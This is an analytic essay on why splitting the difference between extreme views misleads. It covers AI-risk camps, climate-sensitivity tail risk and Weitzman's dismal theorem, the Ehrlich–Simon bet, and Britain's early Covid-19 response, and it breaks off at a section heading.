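Labels like "doomer" are useful shorthand for the policies someone is likely to support, since people who expect disaster tend to want stricter rules. But a label can also make an ordinary estimate look extreme. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. If a columnist calls someone with that estimate a doomer and looks for a sensible position halfway to the people who say zero, the columnist arrives at 2.5 percent, half the median, without having argued that the median is too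 high.

The choice of extremes can also move the middle in policy debates. If campaigners call everyone who opposes a particular AI bill an accelerationist, someone who would support a slightly weaker bill is counted as an extremist, and the apparent middle shifts towards stricter rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) point out in *The Stories We Govern By* that Marc Andreessen casts people who worry about inequality or regulation as "Luddites" or "communists" in his techno-optimist manifesto. This shifts the apparent middle the other way.

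### Three camps on one line

The AI debate has no single midpoint because its positions don't all fit on one line. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare a text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose essay *The Problem* argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, represents people worried about existential risk. Andreessen represents the accelerationists. The Distributed AI Research Institute represents critical scholars, who reject both camps' visions of the future and concentrate on present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. They consider refusing to build a harmful system a perfectly good outcome.

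Their positions are roughly as follows, though individuals in every camp differ:

| | Existential risk camp | Accelerationists | Critical scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI become enormously powerful? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Is extinction a serious danger? | Yes | No | No |
| Should governments restrict AI companies more? | Yes | No | Yes |

Each question leaves a different camp on its own. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) shows that debates divide in all three ways. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI is an existential threat, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Häggström, who works mainly on safety, thinks safety and ethics researchers are natural allies against the accelerationists because both want caution. Émile Torres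 groups safety researchers with accelerationists, arguing that both come from the same futurist movements and would race towards superintelligence together if they thought alignment was solved.

According to the online essay *Humanity's Gambit*, the book *The AI Con* also treats doomers and accelerationists as two sides of the same coin, since both see advanced AI as almost godlike and disagree only about what it will do. *Humanity's Gambit* replies that AI might well become that powerful, and that the possibility is harder to dismiss than the book allows. Whoever is right, an editor who invites only a doomer and an accelerationist will have two guests who agree that AI is about to transform everything. Readers may mistake this for general agreement because the editor left out the people who disagree.

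Suppose someone scored the camps from 0 to 10, first on how powerful they expect AI to become and then on how much regulation they want. The scores might be 9 and 9 for the existential risk camp, 9 and 1 for accelerationists, and 2 and 8 for critical scholars. These numbers are made up, but they show what happens when an editor invites two camps at a time:

| Camps invited | Midpoint on AI's power | Midpoint on regulation |
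|---|---|---|
| Existential risk and accelerationist | 9 | 5 |
| Existential risk and critical | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Accelerationist and critical | 5.5 | 4.5 |

An editor could call any of these the moderate position. Averaging all three camps gives 6.7 and 6, but that weights each camp equally, regardless of its evidence or size. Splitting one camp into two would change the result again.

People also give low estimates of extinction risk for different reasons. Accelerationists tend to think that powerful AI will be good for people, while many critical scholars doubt that AI will become so powerful, so a breakthrough would be evidence against only the scholars' view. Placing both groups at the optimistic end of one scale would hide that difference.

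The little evidence that exists suggests that concern about extinction does not crowd out concern about bias, though people often assume that these camps compete for a fixed amount of attention. Häggström describes an experiment in which people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics. He also cites a preliminary study suggesting that ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, when warnings of extinction were widely reported, though other events that year could explain the increase.

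Oldenburg and Papyshev are right that one line leaves too much out, but they treat their three camps much as others treat two. They say that all three present AI's path as already decided, which narrows the choices governments consider, and they recommend a pragmatic alternative. Yet by their own account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt or strict controls, and the Distributed AI Research Institute thinks people can reshape or reject AI. Neither would have much reason to take these positions if it thought the path was fixed.

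Three camps may still be too few. The heads of the leading AI companies, as Häggström notes, kept racing to build more powerful systems after signing the 2023 statement on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor share the critical scholars' doubts about superintelligence but expect AI to matter a great deal. Placing views on a line can still be useful for a single question with a numerical answer, such as the chance of extinction by 2100 or how many months a safety audit should take. But someone with an extreme answer to the first question could give any answer to the second.

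## Climate change: the central estimate and the worst cases

Climate policy has had a central estimate of climate sensitivity for decades, and nobody got it by averaging the views of optimists and pessimists. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms, on average, if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays at that level. In 1979 a panel of American scientists put it near 3°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, also gave a best estimate of 3°C. It judged 2.5 to 4°C likely (at least a 66 percent chance) and 2 to 5°C very likely (at least 90 percent), and said it could not rule out values above 5°C.

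This range extends further above 3°C than below it, and feedbacks explain why. On its own, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. If feedbacks add back a fraction g of each degree of warming, the total is

1.2/(1 − g)

With a feedback factor g of 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3°C. It falls to 2°C if g is 0.2 lower and rises to 6°C if g is 0.2 higher. So if the true g is 0.6 and two scientists misjudge it by 0.2 in opposite directions, their sensitivity estimates will average 4°C, which is one degree too high.

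### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the worst cases could matter more to policy than the best estimate. His proof, which he called the dismal theorem, goes roughly as follows:

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Economists often set its worth at C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures how much people dislike risk. With η at 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99 percent.
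2. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption. The extra unit is then worth e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.
3. If Y follows a bell curve of known width, disasters become rare so quickly that the average worth of an extra unit is finite.
4. But nobody knows the width, which depends on quantities like climate sensitivity. Researchers have to estimate it from limited evidence, and averaging over the possible widths produces a fat tail, in which probabilities fall only as a power of Y.
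5. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the average is infinite.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Suppose a forecaster thinks the width of a bell curve is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The probability of a result at least 6 units above the average is about 1 in a billion if the width is 1, but about 1 in 740 if it is 2. The forecaster's overall probability is about 1 in 1,500, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the width is 2. More data would help, but the theorem's average would remain infinite with any finite amount of data.

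Taken literally, an infinite average means people should give up nearly everything they have to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He made the average finite by setting a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe, and found that the answer depended heavily on the floor. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that civilisation ends. Nobody knows the right value to put on survival, but if it is 1,000 times people's current consumption, they should be willing to pay about 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. At 100 times, closer to common estimates for a single human life, the same formula gives 33 percent.

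Weitzman concluded that economists who model only the middle of the distribution should have to explain why the tail doesn't matter. He objected to treating small, uncertain probabilities as zero.

### An expected loss that comes mostly from the tail

In his 2011 article, Weitzman compared two probability curves for climate sensitivity. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4 percent chance of at least 10°C, while the thin-tailed one gives less than one in a million. It is hard to tell which curve is right from evidence about ordinary outcomes, because both give those outcomes similar probabilities.

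Weitzman also criticised how economists estimated the harm from warming. A well-known model by William Nordhaus implied that 10°C of warming would reduce world output by only 19 percent. If that warming came after two centuries of steady growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such high temperatures, but other modellers had little else to use.

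The table below uses the fat-tailed probabilities. The losses in the first four rows are close to those in Nordhaus's model, but the last row's 90 percent loss of consumption, for warming above 10°C, is a guess. With η at 2, the harm from losing consumption is proportional to 1/C − 1, where C is the fraction that remains, so losing half counts as 1 and losing 90 percent counts as 9.

| Eventual warming from a doubling | Probability | Consumption lost | Harm | Probability × harm |
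|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3°C | 50% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 to 4.5°C | 35% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.011 |
| 4.5 to 6°C | 9% | 6% | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 6 to 10°C | 4.6% | 13% | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Above 10°C | 1.4% | 90% | 9 | 0.126 |
| **Expected harm** | | | | **about 0.15** |

The least likely outcome in the table contributes about 82 percent of the expected harm. A planner who used only the central estimate of 3°C would expect a consumption loss of about 2 percent, or a harm of 0.02, which is roughly a seventh of the total expected harm.

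This result depends on both a fat tail and severe damage. With the thin-tailed probability, the last row would contribute almost nothing. With the 19 percent loss from Nordhaus's model, it would contribute about 10 percent. If the loss were 99 percent instead of 90, the expected harm would be nine times as large, and it would keep rising as the loss approached 100 percent. The dismal theorem describes the case in which nothing limits this increase.

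### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the assumption that people would pay any price to avoid losing everything. Under Weitzman's original formula, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the millionth power. Real societies accept tiny risks of total ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive, and a sensible theory should allow this.

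Nordhaus also doubted that the tail was fat enough. Using records from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he found that severe falls in output were fairly common, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. But the frequency of falls dropped so quickly with their size that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, twice the value Weitzman used. This is useful evidence about how economies break down, but weaker evidence about a worldwide disaster, because a country in crisis can usually trade with, borrow from or send refugees to countries that aren't.

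Nordhaus proposed a ceiling of about 12°C for climate sensitivity, based on evidence from ancient ice that temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together. Because warming also released carbon dioxide, simply comparing the two exaggerates how much warming the gas caused, and so gives an upper limit. A limit on temperature makes an infinite expected loss harder to reach, but Weitzman had already replied that it doesn't limit the harm, because nobody knows what even 10°C of warming would do.

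Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. The expected harm from an asteroid too large to deflect may be enormous, but that is no reason to build a deflector. Emissions cuts, by contrast, can reduce the risk. On Weitzman's fat-tailed figures, holding greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide instead of 700 would cut the chance of 10°C of warming from 3.2 to 0.8 percent.

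Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the distribution might have a fat tail but denied that this settled how much to spend. He compared two curves that both gave a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C of warming, and assumed that consumption would fall to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level at T degrees. He then capped the worth of an extra unit of consumption at its value for some chosen temperature. His formulas give these averages, with η at 2:

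| Temperature at which the worth stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 7°C | 11.8 | 10 |
| 26°C | 13 | 25 |
| It never stops | 13 | infinite |

In the first row, the case for cutting emissions is stronger under the thin-tailed curve. Extreme warming is less likely under that curve, but moderate warming is more likely, with a 22 percent chance of at least 3°C instead of 16 percent. So someone can reject the dismal theorem, doubt that the tail is fat and still support strong action. Pindyck says a significant probability of catastrophe, even a small one, is enough if the benefit of preventing it is large.

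He also pointed out that climate change is one of many possible catastrophes. If a dozen of them each seemed to justify spending 10 percent of output, preventing them all would cost 120 percent. Weitzman agreed that other dangers deserved study but thought few were comparable. He roughly estimated that a climate cataclysm was about 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid impact over two centuries.

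Pindyck and Nordhaus were right that an infinite expected loss is no guide to how much to spend, and Weitzman was right that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on guesses about the tail. None of the three supported planning for the central estimate alone. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011), which put fat-tailed distributions into a climate-economics model, provides separate evidence for a position between theirs. It reports that estimates of welfare depended strongly on tail risks, but that how much people value the future could still matter. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. According to a New York Review of Books review of his later book, he also thinks uncertainty strengthens the case for action on climate.

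### The effect of a narrower range

When Weitzman wrote, the IPCC's likely range was 2 to 4.5°C. From the 22 studies behind it, he inferred a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C. After allowing for carbon released by thawing soils, he estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

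Nordhaus noticed a statistical mistake in the first inference. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies, which would be correct only if they all relied on the same data. Studies with separate evidence support a narrower range together than each does alone. The IPCC's 2021 range was narrower largely because scientists had combined separate evidence from cloud physics, modern temperatures and ancient climates.

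If the 10 percent chance outside the 2021 range of 2 to 5°C is split evenly, there is about a 5 percent chance of more than 5°C. A fat-tailed curve with that probability and a median of 3°C gives only a 0.2 percent chance of more than 10°C, down from 1.4 percent. In the table of harms, the expected total would fall by about 70 percent, from about 0.15 to 0.04, even though the best estimate of sensitivity hasn't changed. Anyone who followed only the central estimate would have missed this large improvement.

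The last row would still contribute about 44 percent of the expected harm, or 90 percent if warming above 10°C destroyed 99 percent of consumption. The narrower range therefore weakens Weitzman's argument but doesn't refute it. The IPCC also had only medium confidence in the 5°C limit, and there is little evidence about the curve's shape beyond it. The harm from a given amount of warming is still much less certain than the warming itself.

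The delay before full warming also weakens the argument somewhat. According to the abstract posted in Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails*, if climate sensitivity is high, the full warming would take a very long time because the ocean absorbs so much heat. People would have longer to adapt or change course. But greenhouse gases also stay in the air for a long time, so much of the warming might be unavoidable by the time people learned that sensitivity was high.

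### Whether scientists are too cautious

A central estimate can itself be biased. *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and a wrong claim damages a reputation more if it is dramatic than if it is cautious. One example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out possible rapid changes in ice sheet flow, because scientists didn't understand them well enough to model. The range was defensible as a description of what the models could calculate, but readers who took 59 centimetres as the worst case were in effect assuming that these changes would add nothing.

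IPCC reports have also sometimes overstated climate change and its effects. The 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but over the next few decades the planet warmed by closer to 0.2°C per decade, partly because emissions of some gases grew less than the IPCC had assumed. A few examples of caution, chosen after the results are known, can't show that scientists are cautious in general. The criticism that they are too cautious seems strongest for processes that models leave out, and it doesn't justify adding a margin to every climate forecast.

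*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Kemp, Xu and colleagues, argued that researchers had neglected the worst cases, including how warming could combine with war, famine and disease, and called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. In a published reply, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie said that researchers already paid too much attention to extreme scenarios, because many studies assumed implausibly high emissions.

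Both complaints can be correct, because a study that assumes enormous emissions and then calculates the typical response provides little evidence about the chance of an extreme response to realistic emissions, or about how societies would cope with one. Researchers can therefore publish hundreds of studies of an unlikely emissions path and still know little about the tail. Studying a worst case doesn't make it more likely, though readers may mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast.

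### Bill Gates and the "doomsday view"

In October 2025, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Brazil, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published *Three tough truths about climate*, a long memo about climate priorities. Gates (2025) rejected a "doomsday view" in which climate change will decimate civilisation within a few decades and nothing matters more than limiting warming. According to PBS's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*, he told reporters that both people who thought climate unimportant and people who thought it "the only cause and apocalyptic" would disagree with him. This frames the two groups as symmetric extremes, though the memo offers much more than a position between them.

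Gates mainly argues that a middle outcome is likely. He expects the world to be 2 to 3°C warmer in 2100 than in 1850. He thinks this will do serious harm, especially to the poor, but that people will be able to "live and thrive in most places". As evidence of progress, he cites the International Energy Agency's forecast of annual carbon dioxide emissions by 2040, which has fallen from 50 billion tons to 30 billion in ten years.

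Alongside this outcome, Gates argues for continued investment in clean technology, but against paying for emissions cuts with money for health and farming in poor countries. He writes that poverty-related health problems kill about 8 million people a year, while heat kills about 500,000. He also cites a University of Chicago finding that expected economic growth in poor countries would more than halve projected deaths from climate change. SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025) quotes him as saying he would accept another 0.1°C of warming to eradicate malaria.

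Figures from the climate economist Wagner, one of Gates's critics, support this part of Gates's case. Wagner estimates in *How to Measure Climate Progress* that each ton of carbon dioxide emitted today causes about 0.0002 deaths, so preventing one death means avoiding 5,000 tons. Gates says the vaccine fund Gavi saves a life for a little more than $1,000. To save lives as cheaply, emissions cuts would have to cost about 20 cents a ton, far less than most cuts cost. But this comparison counts only deaths, and governments don't have to pay for clean power out of their vaccine budgets. Wagner adds that much clean energy already pays for itself.

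Wagner also accuses Gates of attacking a straw man, since someone can believe that few things matter more than warming without believing that nothing does. The forecast Gates rejects, that climate change *will* destroy civilisation, is equally extreme, and his argument doesn't answer anyone who thinks there is a 1 or 2 percent chance that it will. The climate scholar Mike Hulme, who welcomed the memo, makes a similar leap when he calls climate change a real risk but "not existential" (Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*).

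Gates gives no probability of catastrophe. He mentions the tail only when he remarks that clean technology will matter even more if warming turns out much worse than models predict. Yet his central forecast is compatible with a substantial chance of extreme warming. On Weitzman's fat-tailed figures, greenhouse gas levels that would eventually produce a median warming of 2.5°C also carry a 6.5 percent chance of at least 5°C. With the narrower range of sensitivity, that chance is about 2 percent. Lower emissions forecasts reduce the risk of extreme warming as well as the central estimate, but Gates would need to estimate the remaining risk before deciding how much money to move.

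### The Energy Department's report

Three months before the memo, the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five researchers whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Wright wrote in his foreword that climate change was real but "not the greatest threat facing humanity", which he said was energy poverty. Curry (2025), one of the five researchers, quotes a passage in *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* in which Wright also wrote that many well-meaning people had an "exaggerated or incomplete" view of climate change.

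The foreword describes warming as a real but manageable problem, which is a middle position, but the findings are closer to one end of the debate. In the Department of Energy's *Climate* summary, warming appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and aggressive efforts to limit it could do more harm than good. The working group also concluded that US policy would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. The Environmental Protection Agency drew on the report in its proposal to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Repeal is a policy at one end of the debate, even though the foreword sounds moderate.

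The effects may be too small for thermometers to detect, but that is a poor argument against acting. Nobody can detect the warming from one ton of carbon dioxide either. The United States emits roughly 5 billion tons a year, and by Wagner's figure, one year's emissions would eventually kill about a million people. His figure may be too high, but showing that would require estimating the harm, because small changes across the world can add up to a large loss.

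More than 85 scientists responded with a review of about 450 pages, *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025). Its editors, Dessler and Kopp, concluded that the five had failed to represent the evidence adequately, and that the evidence of danger had grown stronger since 2009. Kopp also said that the five had misrepresented his research, according to The Guardian's *Trump teams contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025). The reviewers objected that the group had met in secret and that nobody had arranged the peer review that federal rules call for. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) complained of "whining and posturing" from climate scientists and said she had seen very little serious criticism.

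The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., one of the critics of *Climate Endgame*, faulted both documents in *Science is Not Team Sport*. He called the five the "Red team" and the reviewers the "Blue team", and wrote that together they had shown how not to assess science. He has a point about procedure, since both groups were self-selected or hand-picked, and each was writing to make a case. But one badly organised assessment can still be much more accurate than another. Counting the scientists on each side doesn't show which is more accurate, and neither would giving both documents equal space, as newspapers once did with the causes of warming. A reader who can't check hundreds of pages would do better to start from the IPCC's assessments, which went through several rounds of open review, and then look for anything either group found that the IPCC had missed.

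## Two past debates: population growth and the start of Covid-19

People still argue about the worst climate outcomes partly because those outcomes, if they come, are decades away. In two other debates, enough time has passed to check the predictions. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned of enormous famines that didn't happen. In January 2020 a few researchers warned that a new virus in China could become a global disaster, and it did.

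### What Ehrlich and Simon expected

Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The world's population was then growing by about 2 percent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and he didn't believe farmers could keep up. He had some reason to worry. India's monsoon had failed two years running in the mid-1960s, and the country was living partly on American grain.

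The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich had left out how people respond to shortages. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human inventiveness, he argued that when a material becomes scarce its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for more of it, waste less, recycle, and invent substitutes. These responses eventually bring the price back down.

Simon offered to bet $10,000 that the prices of raw materials would not rise in the long run, and let his opponent choose the materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. In September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper, for a total of $1,000. If the same metals cost more after inflation in September 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. Over the decade the world's population grew by more than 800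 million, all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The cheque makes the fall in prices look larger than it was. According to Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, the real price of the five metals fell by 36 percent. That is $360 in 1980 money, or about $570 in 1990 money, because consumer prices rose by nearly 60 percent over the decade. Before adjusting for inflation, the basket cost about as much in 1990 as in 1980.

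### How much the bet proved

Simon could easily have lost his bet with Ehrlich. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won in 61.6 percent of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The real bet fell in one of the 15 worst periods for him. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) notes that writers have cited the bet for decades as evidence that environmentalists are misguided doomsayers.

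These figures are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they seem. Each ten-year period shares nine years with the next, and 109 years contain only about ten separate decades. His record is therefore more like six wins in ten than 61 in 99. A fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses 38 percent of the time. The average gain doesn't show that metals were getting scarcer either. If a price halves in one decade and doubles in the next, it ends where it started, but the two returns, −50 and +100 percent, average +25 percent.

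Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) looks at each metal separately, one decade at a time, and finds that the two men would have split the wins about evenly. Over more than a century, prices have fluctuated around a fairly steady level, while annual production has risen 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. That long record supports Simon's view of resources much better than his win in the original bet does.

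The bet was a poor test because both men had made claims about the long run, and a decade of metal prices depends heavily on recessions, wars and cartels. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analyse it as a short sale, in which Simon in effect sold Ehrlich the metals at 1980 prices. Like Ehrlich, traders in 1980 knew that the population was growing. To the extent that prices already reflected this, Ehrlich needed scarcity to be worse than traders expected in order to win.

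### Testing "both men overreached"

The historian Paul Sabin, in *The Bet* (2013), criticises both men. In his account, Ehrlich turned real problems into confident predictions of doom, Simon took a good argument about markets too far and dismissed environmental harm, and their quarrel hardened the divide between their supporters. This seems a fair judgement of the two men, but it's a poor guide to who was right, because that depends on the question.

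Ehrlich was almost entirely wrong about famine. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, not the hundreds of millions he predicted, and the food supply per person has since grown. If a reader in 1968 had taken 200 million deaths as Ehrlich's forecast and zero as his critics', the midpoint of 100 million would have been dozens of times too high. Ehrlich also can't claim that his warning prevented the disaster, since he had written that no emergency programme could.

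Going halfway on Ehrlich's policies would have been worse. He wanted rich countries to stop sending food to nations he considered beyond saving. He also thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead with a proposal to sterilise all men with three or more children. In a single year across 1976 and 1977, India's government sterilised about 8 million people, many of them under pressure or force. It had its own reasons and would have acted without Ehrlich's book, but fear of population growth was one of those reasons. Sterilising half as many people would still have been a grave wrong, and the famine it was meant to prevent wasn't coming.

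How well a midpoint between Simon and Ehrlich predicted prices depends on which of Simon's claims we use. He offered to bet that raw materials would not rise in price in the long run, and for most of the five metals that has held up well. A reader who compromised between that claim and Ehrlich's by expecting a moderate rise would have been wrong. But Simon also believed, more boldly, that resources would keep getting cheaper. Flat prices fall between that and Ehrlich's steep rise, so a midpoint based on this claim did reasonably well.

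Ehrlich was much closer to the truth on environmental damage. After losing the first bet, he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second, on 15 trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, including temperature, carbon dioxide, tropical forests and the number of surviving species. Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare. He compared the offer to refusing to bet on how fast Olympic athletes will run and betting on the condition of the track instead. Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15. Some of the trends were odd measures of harm, since a fall in cropland per person may only mean that each field grows more food, but rising temperatures are harder to dismiss.

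The environmental scientist Donella Meadows described another bet from the same year as Ehrlich's cheque. The climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser, because 1990 was the hottest year on record by all three measures they used. Ellsaesser said Hansen had "lucked out". He may have had a point that one year's result could be luck, as Ehrlich's defenders had about one decade's. But temperatures kept rising in later years, while metal prices did not.

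Someone who took the midpoint between Ehrlich's and Simon's views on every question would therefore have expected far too much famine and too little warming. Those errors don't cancel, because storing grain for a famine that never comes does nothing to limit warming.

### Warnings and reassurance in early 2020

On 26 January 2020, when a few countries outside China had found cases, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, called for early limits on travel. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

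1. People travel more than in past epidemics, so historical rates of spread are too low.
2. A few "superspreaders" cause many of the infections. A small early sample will probably miss them, and so underestimate how many people each case infects.
3. Deaths lag behind diagnoses, so early death rates look too low.
4. Most of what nobody yet knows, such as whether people without symptoms can spread the virus, could make things worse.
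5. Reducing contact is the one measure that works even if estimates of the virus are wrong, so governments should start with it while they know least.

They also warned against two opposite mistakes, calling such caution "paranoia" and believing that nothing can be done.

People without symptoms did turn out to spread the virus, which made it much harder to contain. But the third step was only half right. Early counts missed many mild cases as well as some deaths still to come. In early March the World Health Organization reported that 3.4 percent of people with known cases had died, while later estimates of the death rate among everyone infected in rich countries were mostly below 1 percent. Norman and colleagues also argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to risks that could eventually wipe out humanity. Covid-19 was never likely to do that, so their advice has to be justified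 on more ordinary grounds.

Many journalists were more worried about panic than about the virus. Alexander's essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) collects examples. Vox tweeted that the virus would not become a deadly pandemic. The Daily Beast complained that it was dominating the headlines when flu was the real threat, and the New York Times ran a piece called "The pandemic panic". These are hand-picked embarrassing examples, so they don't show what typical coverage was like. The comparison with flu was true but useless. In January the new virus had killed fewer people than flu, but on 6 February Kelsey Piper of Vox reported 24,324 cases in China, 3,887 of them new that day. That is growth of 19 percent in one day, and at that rate cases double every four days.

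Alexander blames a habit of treating an unproven danger as no danger more than he blames poor prediction, because even the best forecasters missed what was coming. On 20 February, superforecasters gave only a 3 percent chance that the world would have 200,000 known cases a month later, which it did. American share prices had reached a record high eight days earlier. Anyone who said in February that there probably wouldn't be a disaster should have put a number on "probably". If that number was 90 percent, the headline should have been a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe.

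He illustrates this with a survey he ran about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can later revive them. Regular users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for the service, gave it a 12 percent chance of working, while people with no interest in it gave it 15 percent. Both groups may have been far too hopeful, but they clearly differed in how much they valued a small chance of revival.

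British ministers knew of a worst case in which 80 percent of the population caught the virus. With a 1 percent fatality rate, more than 500,000 people would have died. If this scenario had a 10 percent probability, the expected loss was more than 50,000 lives, easily enough to justify more testing and cancelling large gatherings. Alexander therefore recommends measures similar to those of Norman and colleagues, even though he relies on the cost-benefit reasoning that they reject.

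A middle *estimate* would have served people well in February 2020. If the calm side put the risk at 3 percent and the alarmed side at 50, the average was 26.5 percent and the midpoint in odds was 15 percent. Either figure justified acting at once. Instead, people took a middle tone, or expected a middle outcome like a bad flu season, and felt they had already allowed for the risk. Piper did better. She was wrong that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic", but she also wrote that the nightmare was still possible, and she soon advised readers to stock up on food and supplies. UnHerd quotes similar advice from an interviewee named Liptay, who would tell a government to prepare for the 95 percent outcome rather than the 50 percent one.

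Alexander's reasoning can excuse too much, though. He praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare for Covid-19 and had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, when she quoted an official projection of a million cases. There were about 30,000. He says this doesn't count as a failed prediction, because she meant only that the epidemic might become that bad. That defence is reasonable for one warning, but if it covered every warning, no number of false alarms could count against the person who raised them.

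### Britain's lost month

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its *Module 2 Report* on the government's decisions. Hallett wrote in the report that February 2020 "was a lost month".

According to the executive summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), it should have been clear by the end of January that the virus was a serious and immediate threat. Yet the government's emergency committee and the Cabinet did not meet during the school holidays in mid-February, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair the committee until 2 March. The Inquiry blames this partly on his optimism that the virus would come to nothing and on scepticism drawn from earlier disease scares in Britain. Officials had also assured him, wrongly, that the country was well prepared.

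On 3 March the government published a plan to contain the virus first and then delay its spread. It was already out of date, though it looked balanced. Britain had 39 confirmed cases and so little testing capacity that the true number was certainly much higher. The government's scientific advisory committee, SAGE, recommended waiting until nearer the peak to impose restrictions. Its members worried about the social and economic damage, and about "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would stop complying if restrictions began too early. The Inquiry says this idea had no basis in behavioural science.

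England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, also didn't want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment, according to the BBC's account of the report. The Inquiry calls this the wrong approach. Other countries' restraint was weak evidence of how far the virus had spread in Britain, because most of them were also short of tests and waiting to see what others did. Staying close to other countries is still often sensible, since they may know something.

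On 13 March SAGE concluded that there were several times as many cases as it had thought. The government advised people to keep their distance from 16 March, closed schools and pubs from 20 March, and ordered everyone to stay at home on 23 March. By then cases were doubling every three to four days. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies the number of infections by 3.4 to 5.

Whether a moderate policy could work therefore depended on its timing. Hallett thinks that if the government had introduced the restrictions of 16 March sooner, the full lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. After a delay of a week or two, the same restrictions were too weak, so cautious officials who had waited to avoid an extreme policy made one more likely.

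Weak compromises also failed that autumn. The Inquiry found that England's limit of six people per gathering and its system of local tiers were unlikely to be effective. In Northern Ireland, experts advised six weeks of restrictions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that divided ministers agreed to four weeks, extended the restrictions for a week, let them lapse for a week and then brought them back for two more. Cases rose by 25 percent around the time of the lapse, though other causes may have contributed.

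### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

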